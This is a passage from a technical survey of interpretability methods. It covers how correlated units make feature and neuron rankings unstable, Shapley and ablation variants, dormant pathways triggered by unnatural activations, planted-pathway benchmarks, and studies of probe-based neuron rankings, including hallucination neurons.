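| SHAP's random sampling only, for one fixed neural network | 47 (11%) |

Sampling noise explains little of the 87%. SHAP estimates scores for neural networks from random samples, which could cause some flips, but this noise made only 11% of pairs unstable, and a larger sample lowered that to 4%.

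The XGBoost figure of 37% is inflated because each run used a new split into training and test data and so computed the scores on different cases. With the split and the scored cases fixed, 23% of pairs were still unstable. In a related experiment that varied only which rows XGBoost sampled, the figure was 15%. The neural-network result probably needs a similar correction. It also includes flips that the theorem does not explain. By the paper's grouping, about 69% of the 435 pairs, or 301, are within a correlated group, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must contain features from different groups.

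It is also unclear how close two features' true effects must be for their order to become unstable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the effects, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

Still, the problem seems common. In 52 of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 0.1. They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. Giving "income" as the reason would be more stable and would not suggest a distinction that the data cannot support.

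### Averaging over retrained models

The paper's proposed cure is to train *M* models, average each feature's SHAP scores and rank the averages. To decide whether a difference is large enough to report, Caraker and colleagues compute

*Z* = |average difference in score| / (*s*/√*M*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model. They treat the pair as tied if *Z* is below 1.96.

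Averaging helps in most cases. On simulated features with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, it lowered the flip rate within groups from 16–19% for single models to 3–4% for averages of 25 models. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that the stability of the whole ranking on the tumour data rose from 0.339 to 0.925.

But the pairs that motivated the theorem are harder. The tumour data include a perimeter and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98:

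| Models averaged | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.466 |
| 5 | 0.438 |
| 10 | 0.452 |
| 25 | 0.298 |
| 50 | 0 |

Averaging ten models was no better than using one. The zero at 50 isn't evidence of success, because the team trained only 50 models and there was no second set of 50 to compare. Two random sets of 25 drawn from the same 50 share half their members on average, so the figure of 0.298 is probably too low as well.

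Caraker and colleagues' own formula gives a less optimistic estimate. If Δ is the true average difference between two scores and σ its standard deviation, then to get the order wrong only 5% of the time takes

*M* = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For this pair, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so *M* is about 120. Averaging the scores over 50 new models would put the pair in the wrong order about 14% of the time, by the same calculation.

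If two features matter exactly equally, no number of models is enough to rank them reliably, because the averaged difference is equally likely to fall on either side of zero. In practice, ties come from the cutoff for *Z* rather than from the averaging, so they depend on how many models a team can train. With Δ/σ at 0.15, *Z* should be around 0.75 for 25 models and reach 1.96 at about 170. A team with 25 models would probably report a tie, and a team with several hundred would probably report an order. Such a tie means there is too little evidence to rank the features, and it doesn't show that they are equally important.

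### From input features to hidden units

An auditor often has one fixed model. Ranking its features by their scores is then faithful, and the ranking is automatically stable because there is no other model to compare it with. Only exact ties require an arbitrary choice. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes the set of good models, not a single deployed one. In example network 2, reporting a tie between A and B would be a mistake because the output depends only on A, so editing B has no effect.

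*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. The objection matters to a scientist who wants to know how networks in general solve a task, or to a developer who will soon retrain the model. It matters less for an audit, because an audit examines the particular model that people are using.

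Hidden units also need to be matched across runs before anyone can check whether two of them exchanged ranks. An input feature such as income is the same column of data in every run, but neuron 12 in one run has no particular connection to neuron 12 in the next. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping two units in a layer along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

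Bali and colleagues match attention heads by comparing their attention patterns on the same prompts. For each head, they find the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs and average these similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth, meaning that many heads in the middle of the network have no close counterpart. They also found that the less stable heads in deeper layers tend to be more influential than others in the same layer.

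Matching units across runs is hardest for correlated units like A and B. These two always have the same activation, so matching by activation could pair A in one run with either A or B in another. Matching by effect on the output could distinguish them, but it would rely on the scores that the comparison is supposed to test.

Applying the theorem to hidden units would therefore require several equally good networks, a way to match their units without using the scores, and evidence that matched units swap ranks between networks. Matching is unnecessary if a developer freezes the layers up to A, B and C and retrains only the later ones, because the three units keep their identities and act as input features for the rest of the network. The functions 2*a* + 1.5*c* and 2*b* + 1.5*c* fit the data equally well and rank A and B in opposite orders, so the theorem applies. Retraining the later layers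 of a real model several times would show how often such reversals happen in practice.

Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model should also keep units roughly comparable. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times, but they ranked input words by the attention each word received and did not score hidden units. Across the five runs, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights, 88% were unstable, so estimates of instability depend heavily on which alternative models are compared.

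The same proof works for a single fixed network if we replace models with scoring methods. In example network 1, a path that switches A on first gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and a path that switches B on first gives the reverse, so no complete ranking agrees with both. But for this version we have to argue that the two paths are equally legitimate, whereas anyone can measure whether two models are equally accurate.

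### Group Shapley and Owen values

A group Shapley value treats several units as one player, so they switch on and off together. In example network 1 with a zero baseline, the group of A and B adds 1 whether or not C is on, and C adds 0.4 whether or not the group is on, so the group scores 1 and C scores 0.4. A group of thirty copies of A would still score 1, which avoids the dilution that occurs with individual Shapley values.

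Grouping also removes the disagreement between methods. The group column shows the effect of changing both units at once for removal and restoration, and the sum of the two units' scores for the other two methods.

| Method | A | B | A and B as a group | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| restoration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

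The methods agree on the group because A and B interact only with each other. When a group's members interact with units outside it, the group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. Suppose the output is min(*a*, *b*, *c*), which is 1 only if all three units are on. Each unit's Shapley value is 1/3, so A and B have 2/3 between them. If A and B are treated as a group, there are only two players, and the output is 1 only if both are on, so the group and C each get 1/2.

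Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, give individual scores that add up to the group's score. They average only over orders in which the members of each group switch on one directly after another. Here there are four such orders:

A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; C, B, A

The last unit in each order adds 1 and the others add nothing. C is last in two of the four orders, so it gets 1/2, while A and B get 1/4 each. In example network 1, the same four orders give A and B 0.5 each and C 0.4. These scores match the Shapley values because C does not interact with A or B. Owen values preserve the group's total when its units interact with units outside it, but they still leave A and B tied.

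### Ablating a shared direction

Scoring a group requires a list of its members. An experimenter who suspects that many units carry the same signal can remove the signal from all of them at once. Let **h** be the list of a layer's activations and **d** a pattern of weights over those activations, scaled to length 1. Ablating the direction **d** means replacing **h** with

**h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**

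The first term of example network 1 multiplies the activations by weights 1, 2 and 0. With all units on, removing the direction (1, 2, 0) changes the activations from (1, 1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2, 1). The sum inside the bracket becomes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the output falls from 1.4 to 0.4. Removing both A and B causes the same drop, although here neither unit is at zero.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared disabling single units with removing directions from a layer's whole output. The language model had 125 million parameters and modified MLPs in which some units combine two learned signals as "both" or "the first but not the second". One readable unit in the first layer separates very common tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words. Disabling it changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the corresponding direction from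 the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that experimenters should ablate directions instead of units when a network is redundant. The ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random direction is a weak control. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of the variation. A fairer control would be a direction with as much variation as the one under test. The tiny effect of one unit also doesn't prove redundancy, since one unit among thousands may matter little even without redundancy.

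Removing the modified units in every layer at once gives better evidence. This raised the loss by 5.16 nats, whereas the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. Evidently, later layers compensate for some of the damage to a single layer, or several layers carry overlapping information. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models with ordinary MLPs.

Direction ablation also cannot identify which units affect the output. In example network 2, removing the direction that gives A and B equal weights lowers the output by 2, even though B has no effect on the output. This shows that the shared signal matters, but learning that only A passes it on still requires removing individual units or inspecting the weights.

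### Sufficient sets

A tie can hide how the tied units work together. The function 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.4*c* has the same Shapley values as example network 1, but listing the smallest sufficient sets distinguishes the two. Network 1 can produce 1.4 with C and either A or B, with the remaining unit off, while the additive function needs all three. For pruning network 1, this list is more useful than a tie because it shows that either A or B can be removed, but not both.

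Such lists can become very long. A network with 20 separate redundant pairs has 2²⁰ (more than a million) smallest sufficient sets, although "one unit from each pair" describes them all. A search algorithm normally returns one set without indicating how many others it could have returned.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that had learned simple Boolean functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Even in example network 1, six of the eight possible sets of units reproduce the behaviour if it is defined as an output of at least 1. Choosing the smallest set still leaves two options, A and B.

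Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar lack of uniqueness in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They trained a selection of connections to solve the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The first set has 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. GPT-2 gets the right name every time with either set, but the two share only 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance predicts, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

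Each set also seems necessary. When either one is removed, the rest of the model chooses the right name only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the rest of the model still contains over 90% of the other set, which can solve the task alone when complete. Either the connections shared by the two sets are important, or those outside both sets interfere. The search was also designed to find sets whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains why each set seems necessary.

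Chen and colleagues found an even smaller set of three connections, and their search could still find another good set when any one of the three was excluded. They distinguish these alternatives from backup heads and argue that several mechanisms coexist in the normal model. Their experiments do not establish this, because each test switches off everything outside the chosen set. An optimiser selecting freely from about 32,500 connections may assemble a mechanism that the intact model does not use. Their standard is also lenient, because the right name only has to be more probable than the wrong one. The results are strong evidence that passing such a test does not make a circuit *the* mechanism, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms GPT-2 normally uses.

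### Where to draw the boundary

Defenders of individual scores can reply that groups only move the arbitrary choice. Someone has to decide which units belong together, and that decision can change the result. These are the group Shapley values for different groupings of example network 1:

| Grouping | Scores |
|---|---|
| each unit separately | A 0.5, B 0.5, C 0.4 |
| A with B | pair 1, C 0.4 |
| A with C | pair 0.9, B 0.5 |

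C ranks last in the first two cases and belongs to the top group in the third. Larger groups also tend to score higher because they contain more units, so a ranking of groups partly reflects how finely someone divided the units.

Correlation alone is not enough to decide which units to group. Caraker and colleagues recommend grouping features whose correlation exceeds 0.5, but they used a cutoff of 0.3 for a set of German credit records. Any cutoff can also create chains. If P and Q have a correlation of 0.6, and so do Q and R, a cutoff of 0.5 links all three, although the correlation between P and R could be as low as −0.28. Ties have the same problem: P can tie with Q, and Q with R, while P ranks clearly above R. Correlation would also group A and B in example network 2, where the output uses only one of them.

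Using the architecture's existing parts avoids some of these choices. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports that when the inputs supplying the patched activations changed, almost all the components whose significance changed were single heads, while whole blocks were stable. In the protein model ESM-3, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that 83% of the attention heads that appeared in any of five circuits appeared in at least four, compared with 36% of the neurons. But whole blocks contain many mechanisms, so a coarse group may be stable because it is too broad to be very informative about a particular behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also warns that circuits can change substantially when equivalent examples replace the original ones.

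It is better to group units so that few interactions cross the group boundaries. We can test a group by removing it from the full network, then restoring it with everything else off. In example network 1, both experiments give 1 for A and B together. For A and C together, removal gives 0.4 and restoration gives 1.4, because the boundary separates two redundant units. In example network 2, the two experiments agree for every unit alone, so there is no reason to group A with B despite their perfect correlation.

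An exact match is unlikely in a real model, so researchers have to choose how large a discrepancy to accept. The whole network always passes the test, so the test is useful only for finding small groups. Even the 26-head name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small does poorly. Removing it lowered the logit gap by 4.75, but other figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply that restoring it with the remaining 118 heads ablated would raise the gap by only 2.24. A report that treats the circuit as a group should give both numbers.

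## Whether unnatural activations are valid evidence

To test whether A and B are redundant, an experimenter has to switch one off while the other stays on. No input does this, because A and B always have the same activation, so the experimenter has to put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Researchers disagree about whether the network's response in that state is evidence of how it normally works.

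### Combinations that no input produces

With C on, the example networks respond to the four settings of A and B as follows:

| *a* | *b* | Occurs on some input | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The middle rows contain all the experimental evidence that A and B are redundant in network 1 and that only A matters in network 2. Removing a single unit creates these states, as does computing interventional Shapley values. Integrated gradients follows a straight path that keeps A and B equal but passes through half-active states that also never occur. A straight line between two natural states can pass through unnatural ones, as *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) points out for images. The conditional value function avoids such states but gives B credit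 in network 2, where only A matters.

Training does not directly constrain the middle rows. Suppose network 2 had another hidden unit that computes max(0, *b* − *a*) and has an outgoing weight of 2. This unit is 0 on every input, so it doesn't change the network's normal outputs. But when an experimenter removes A, the extra unit becomes active and keeps the output at 3.5, so A's removal score falls from 2 to 0. If the outgoing weight were 10, removing A would raise the output to 11.5.

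### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that an intervention can produce the expected answer by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that normally has no effect on the output. Their toy network copies its input *x* into hidden units H1 and H3, while H2 is always 0. The output is

0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

Like B in example network 2, H1 is perfectly correlated with the unit that the output uses but has no influence on the output itself. Suppose an experimenter patches the direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally, using an input of 5 as the source and an input of 1 as the target. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if the input had changed to 5. But H3 is still 1, so the whole change came through H2, which no input activates.

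In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such effects are "simply facts about how networks work", which a good method should discover. They also found a flaw in the proposed test for illusions, which compares a patch with the part of it that the next layer can read. Patching H3 alone is clearly the right explanation of the toy network, yet it fails the test because the full patch gives 5 and the readable part gives 1.8.

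Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. In the name-completion experiment, patches inside GPT-2's MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, although the unpatched model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching directions needs additional evidence, not that it is unsuitable in general.

The objection to the test is sound, but the worry remains because the toy network plainly does not copy its input through H2. The two sides are partly answering different questions. With an outgoing weight of 2, the extra unit in network 2 turns the first term into 2 × max(*a*, *b*), so A and B are redundant. Someone who plans to delete A needs to know that, but it would be wrong to say that A contributes nothing when explaining why the network normally outputs 3.5. The same unit can be both a backup and part of a dormant pathway,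 and whether finding it is informative or distracting depends on the claim being made.

Defenders of ablation can also point out that a network's response to an unnatural state is often specific to what was removed. For example, the backup name movers stood out when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but not after other removals that did similar damage.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

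Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a state divergent if no natural input produces it. They prove that copying some units' values from one natural state into another is guaranteed to give a natural state only if every combination of the units' values occurs naturally. A and B violate this condition because only two of their four combinations occur. If units are less strongly correlated, divergence is not certain, because the rarer combinations may still occur on some inputs.

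Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods. The first adds the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which direction in a layer's activations to copy from one input to another. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was. This suggests divergence is common across methods, but they tested each method on only one model and did not measure how often divergence misleads researchers.

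Divergence is harmless, in their terms, if it doesn't affect the later computation. Switching off B in network 2 is harmless because B has no outgoing weight. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output under the intervention. In one of their toy circuits, adding the average difference between two classes changes the predicted class for both test inputs. For one of them, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

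Another of their examples needs no silent unit. The output is

*h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

and its sign decides the answer. The first two units always have equal activations, so they cancel. With all four at 1, the output is 1. Copying *h*₂ = 3 from another natural state lowers it to −1 and reverses the decision, even though this pair never affects a decision on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

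An intervention can also look harmless on the tested prompts but change behaviour on others. Ruling this out would require testing every context. They stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested, so no list of harmless divergences can suit every purpose.

Requiring every state to be natural would be too strict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector to a model's activations almost surely produces states that no prompt can reproduce. This is a good reason not to use steering to test what prompts can elicit. But the proof relies on prompts being countable while activations vary continuously, so it applies to tiny changes as well as large ones. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's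 value almost exactly, which makes nearly any intervention on it unnatural. A useful test therefore has to identify which unnatural states mislead.

### Pathways planted in four models

In a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen solved this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

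The models chose between "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", or between "is" and "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". Each intervention changed the residual stream at one position to produce the correct answer to a second prompt. It succeeded if the model then ranked that answer above the other.

In each configuration, Liu and Chen planted 24 units in a later MLP layer. Each unit measures the layer's input along a direction *u* and computes

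max(0, *u* · *input* − threshold)

with the threshold set slightly above the largest value on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's answers do not change. They switch on only if an intervention pushes the later state past the threshold. Some pathways write directly to the output, and others drive one existing neuron or 64 of them. In the hardest version, the pathway drives 128 existing neurons but clips each to its natural range, so that only their combination is unnatural.

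To establish the ground truth, the researchers compared each intervention's results when the planted pathways were on and when they were off. If the intervention succeeded but turning the pathways off flipped the decision, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

They then asked whether a detector could find these cases without access to the labels. The obvious signal is the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural one. Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, instead looks at later layers. It forces every later MLP neuron at the final position back into the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

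score = lost margin / typical natural margin

with negative values counted as zero. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, which could correct unnatural combinations too. The table gives the AUROC (the same measure as ROC-AUC) for telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, with 0.5 as chance. The ranges cover all four models.

| Task and type of pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Range test | Variant |
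|---|---|---|---|
| gender, single units leave their range | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| gender, only the combination is unnatural | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| agreement, single units leave their range | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| agreement, only the combination is unnatural | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance scores below chance for every model and pathway. The misleading interventions tend to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. Staying close to natural activations therefore does not guarantee a valid result.

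The range test works well when single units leave their range, but partly because restoring those units nearly repeats the procedure that defined the labels. It is unreliable when only the combination of units is unnatural. The variant helps in both Pythia models but is at or near chance on the gender task in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

Correlated units produce this last case. When A is on and B is off, each unit has a value it takes on half of the inputs, and only the combination is abnormal, so forcing each unit back into its own range changes nothing. A later unit that computes the difference between A and B would leave its range, and the test would catch it. But if the difference affects many later neurons slightly, all of them can stay within their ranges, as in the hardest version of the benchmark.

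The benchmark does not establish how misleading ordinary removal scores are. Its interventions alter whole states or directions in the residual stream rather than ablating single neurons. It also tests what detectors can find when a hidden pathway exists, but does not measure how often training creates one.

Learned interventions carry an additional risk because optimisation can find the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their decision margin from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped less when they also barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. On the gender task, it then reduced successes, in one case from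 66% of attempts to 17%, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

However, a surprisingly large effect does not always indicate a hidden pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) explains why copying one learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest has the opposite effect. For example, one of the copied units with outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5 changes the output more alone than both do together. Training DAS to match the network's actual effect, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess.

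### Evidence from unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the range test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a successful intervention as suspect if forcing later neurons back into range removed more than a typical natural margin. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect for any standard type of intervention, and in Qwen2.5-7B none were. Even when they barred DAS from the strongest natural component in Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 DAS successes were suspect.

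Qwen2.5-7B produced possible exceptions under the same restriction. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes were suspect, as were 10 of 71 on the gender task. All the suspect cases came from interventions at the final token, which drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range without activating silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may compensate when the test restricts earlier ones, and there is no ground truth to check against.

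These low rates are reassuring about single units leaving their range but are almost no evidence about unnatural combinations. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. Even if hidden pathways that respond to combinations were common in ordinary models, this check would miss nearly all of them.

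### Resampling

Resample ablation takes its replacement values from other inputs, so it avoids the extreme values, measured on the dose axis, that zero ablation can create. The combination of values may still be unnatural, even though each value is natural on its own. For example, if A and B are both off and the experimenter resamples only A, half of the draws switch A on while B stays off.

Drawing A and B together from one input solves this problem in the example networks. The pair is then always natural, and so is its combination with C, because C is independent of both. But this measures only the joint effect of A and B, so it can't show which of the two the output uses.

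Another option is conditional resampling, which draws a unit's new value only from inputs where the other units have their current values. If B is on, A's new value must be 1, so nothing changes. A would score zero in network 2, although the output depends on A. No experiment that stays within natural states can distinguish two perfectly correlated units.

Even natural values can distort a score. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model into a state that did not occur in training. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the experimenter inserts the value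 from the wrong input, the classifier will be certain of the wrong answer, and the measured damage will be much larger.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the unit with whichever constant does the least damage:

*v*\* = the *v* that minimises E[ *L*( *y*(*x*; *hᵢ* ← *v*), *y*(*x*) ) ]

where *L* measures the difference between the altered and original outputs. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do better. The damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

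On example network 1, with *L* as the squared difference and an average over all the natural inputs, the scores are:

| Replacement | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| mean | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| resample | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| optimal | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Mean ablation ranks B first, but all of B's score comes from inputs where both units should be off and the inserted average sets B partly on. Resampling has a similar problem. Optimal ablation removes this error, and both units again score zero.

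For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Its ranking of these components was also closest to the ranking from patching in activations from the same sentence with random names, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. Finding the constants takes extra training. Mueller and colleagues, who include the method in their benchmark, start from the mean and allow up to 1,000 training steps.

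Optimal ablation still creates unnatural combinations. The best constant for A in network 1 is 0, which leaves A off and B on for half of the inputs. If a unit always carries precise information about the input, there may also be no neutral value to insert. And because the method selects the constant that does the least damage, it can select one that activates a dormant pathway. In the version of network 2 with the extra unit, setting A to 0 leaves every output unchanged, so A scores zero.

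Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may activate otherwise unused mechanisms. They think a network is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy would waste its capacity. This argument is less reassuring because GPT-2 small has backup heads for the name-completion task on which Li and Janson tested the method.

Training with dropout would address the cause of the problem. A network that has often run with random units set to zero has learned to treat zero as missing information, so training has shaped its response to A on and B off. But this requires training a new network, which may work differently from the one under study. Li and Janson also expect dropout to spread each computation over more units, so although removal scores would be more reliable, the network would have more redundancy to untangle.

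## Whether stable or agreed rankings are correct

Removal experiments take many runs, and their results are open to the objections about unnatural activations. Researchers therefore often check a ranking in easier ways. They score the units again on new data to see whether the order holds, or they compare it with the order from another method. A wrong ranking can pass both checks. In example network 2, the output uses A and ignores B, but the two always have the same activation. A method that looks only at activations will give them equal scores on every sample of data, and a second method of that kind will agree with the first. (Retraining can also reorder the units, but here the network stays fixed.)

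### Encoded information and used information

Many early rankings of neurons in language models came from probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word, such as tense, from a network's activations. Researchers ranked neurons by the probe's weights, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe performed with only the top neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified two faults in this practice.

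A good probe can perform well even when the neuron ranking is poor. In about half of 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, one probe did better with random neurons, or even bottom-ranked neurons, than another probe did with its own top-ranked neurons.

The second fault is that probes measure what activations encode, whether or not the model uses it. In most cases the researchers could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 of multilingual BERT to zero without changing how often the model predicted the wrong word. Shifting neurons towards their average values for a different property was much better at changing the predictions. When they shifted 50 neurons to change the gender of Spanish words, 37% of the predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero produced no such changes.

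Probeless was the most effective ranking in these interventions, although it had usually come behind the other two in the probing tests. It sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between, for example, past and present tense. The comparison somewhat favours Probeless, because the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that same difference. Even so, a ranking's success in the probing tests was a poor guide to whether it had found the neurons the model relied on.

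### Agreement between methods

Nobody knows the correct ranking for a real model, so Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, proposed judging methods by how well they agree. They hypothesized that neurons picked out by several methods are more informative than others, and compared six methods on BERT and two related models.

Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, though the paper's summary gives that figure for the methods in general. On BERT, an elastic-net probe shared up to 66% with Probeless and up to 64% with a lasso probe, while a ridge probe shared at most 29% with any other method. The three probes differ only in how they penalise large weights, which matters a great deal when neurons are correlated.

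The hypothesis has some support. Probeless agreed most with the other methods, and a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations agreed least. These were also the best and worst of the three rankings in Antverg and Belinkov's interventions on multilingual BERT. But methods can agree because they share a goal. Antverg and Belinkov point out that Probeless and a linear probe both look for neurons that separate the classes, so we would expect them to find similar neurons even if the model used different ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and outvote a better method.

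### Planting the right answer

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested rankings against a known answer instead of relying on agreement. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ends. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only the weights leaving those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. A good ranking should then put those neurons first.

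When the planted set was 0.1% of the neurons, each method's own top 0.1% contained this percentage of it:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned mask, nearly on or off | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| learned mask, any strength | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| zeroing neurons one at a time | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| integrated gradients (IG) | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| size of activation | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 |
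| random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the methods did far better than chance, but in GPT-2 XL, IG and single removal missed more than 85% of the planted neurons. The learned masks found many more. One likely reason is that they adjust all neurons together, so they can account for how neurons combine.

Planted text may not resemble what a model learns in its original training, so Chang and colleagues also used passages that the models had already memorised, such as licence terms and the digits of pi. They zeroed the top-ranked neurons and measured how much of the passage each model forgot. The five methods ranked in the same overall order as on planted text. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons chosen by the best mask erased 57.7% of the target tokens on average, but it also damaged other memorised passages. A method can therefore find neurons that matter for a passage but are not specific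 to it. In *LACUNA* (2026), a later testbed for methods that make models forget facts, some methods largely suppressed the targeted facts, yet their localisation precision was close to 0.5, the value expected by chance.

### Hallucination neurons

A small set of neurons can predict a behaviour even if the behaviour is not localised in them. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse probe to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was a hallucination, meaning plausible but false. The probe used each MLP neuron's share of its layer's output and gave almost every neuron a weight of zero. In six models, the remaining neurons, always fewer than one in a thousand, predicted hallucinations with 70 to 84% accuracy. The same number of random neurons reached 56 to 68%, which suggests that the signal is widespread. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the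 models more willing to accept false premises and harmful instructions.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues retested the claim on Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They had the model answer each question ten times and kept only questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Detection worked again, and for Gemma the AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.81 on general trivia (TriviaQA), 0.97 on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.63 on web searches (NQ-Open).

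They then tested whether the probe had found particular neurons or just a convenient selection from a larger group:

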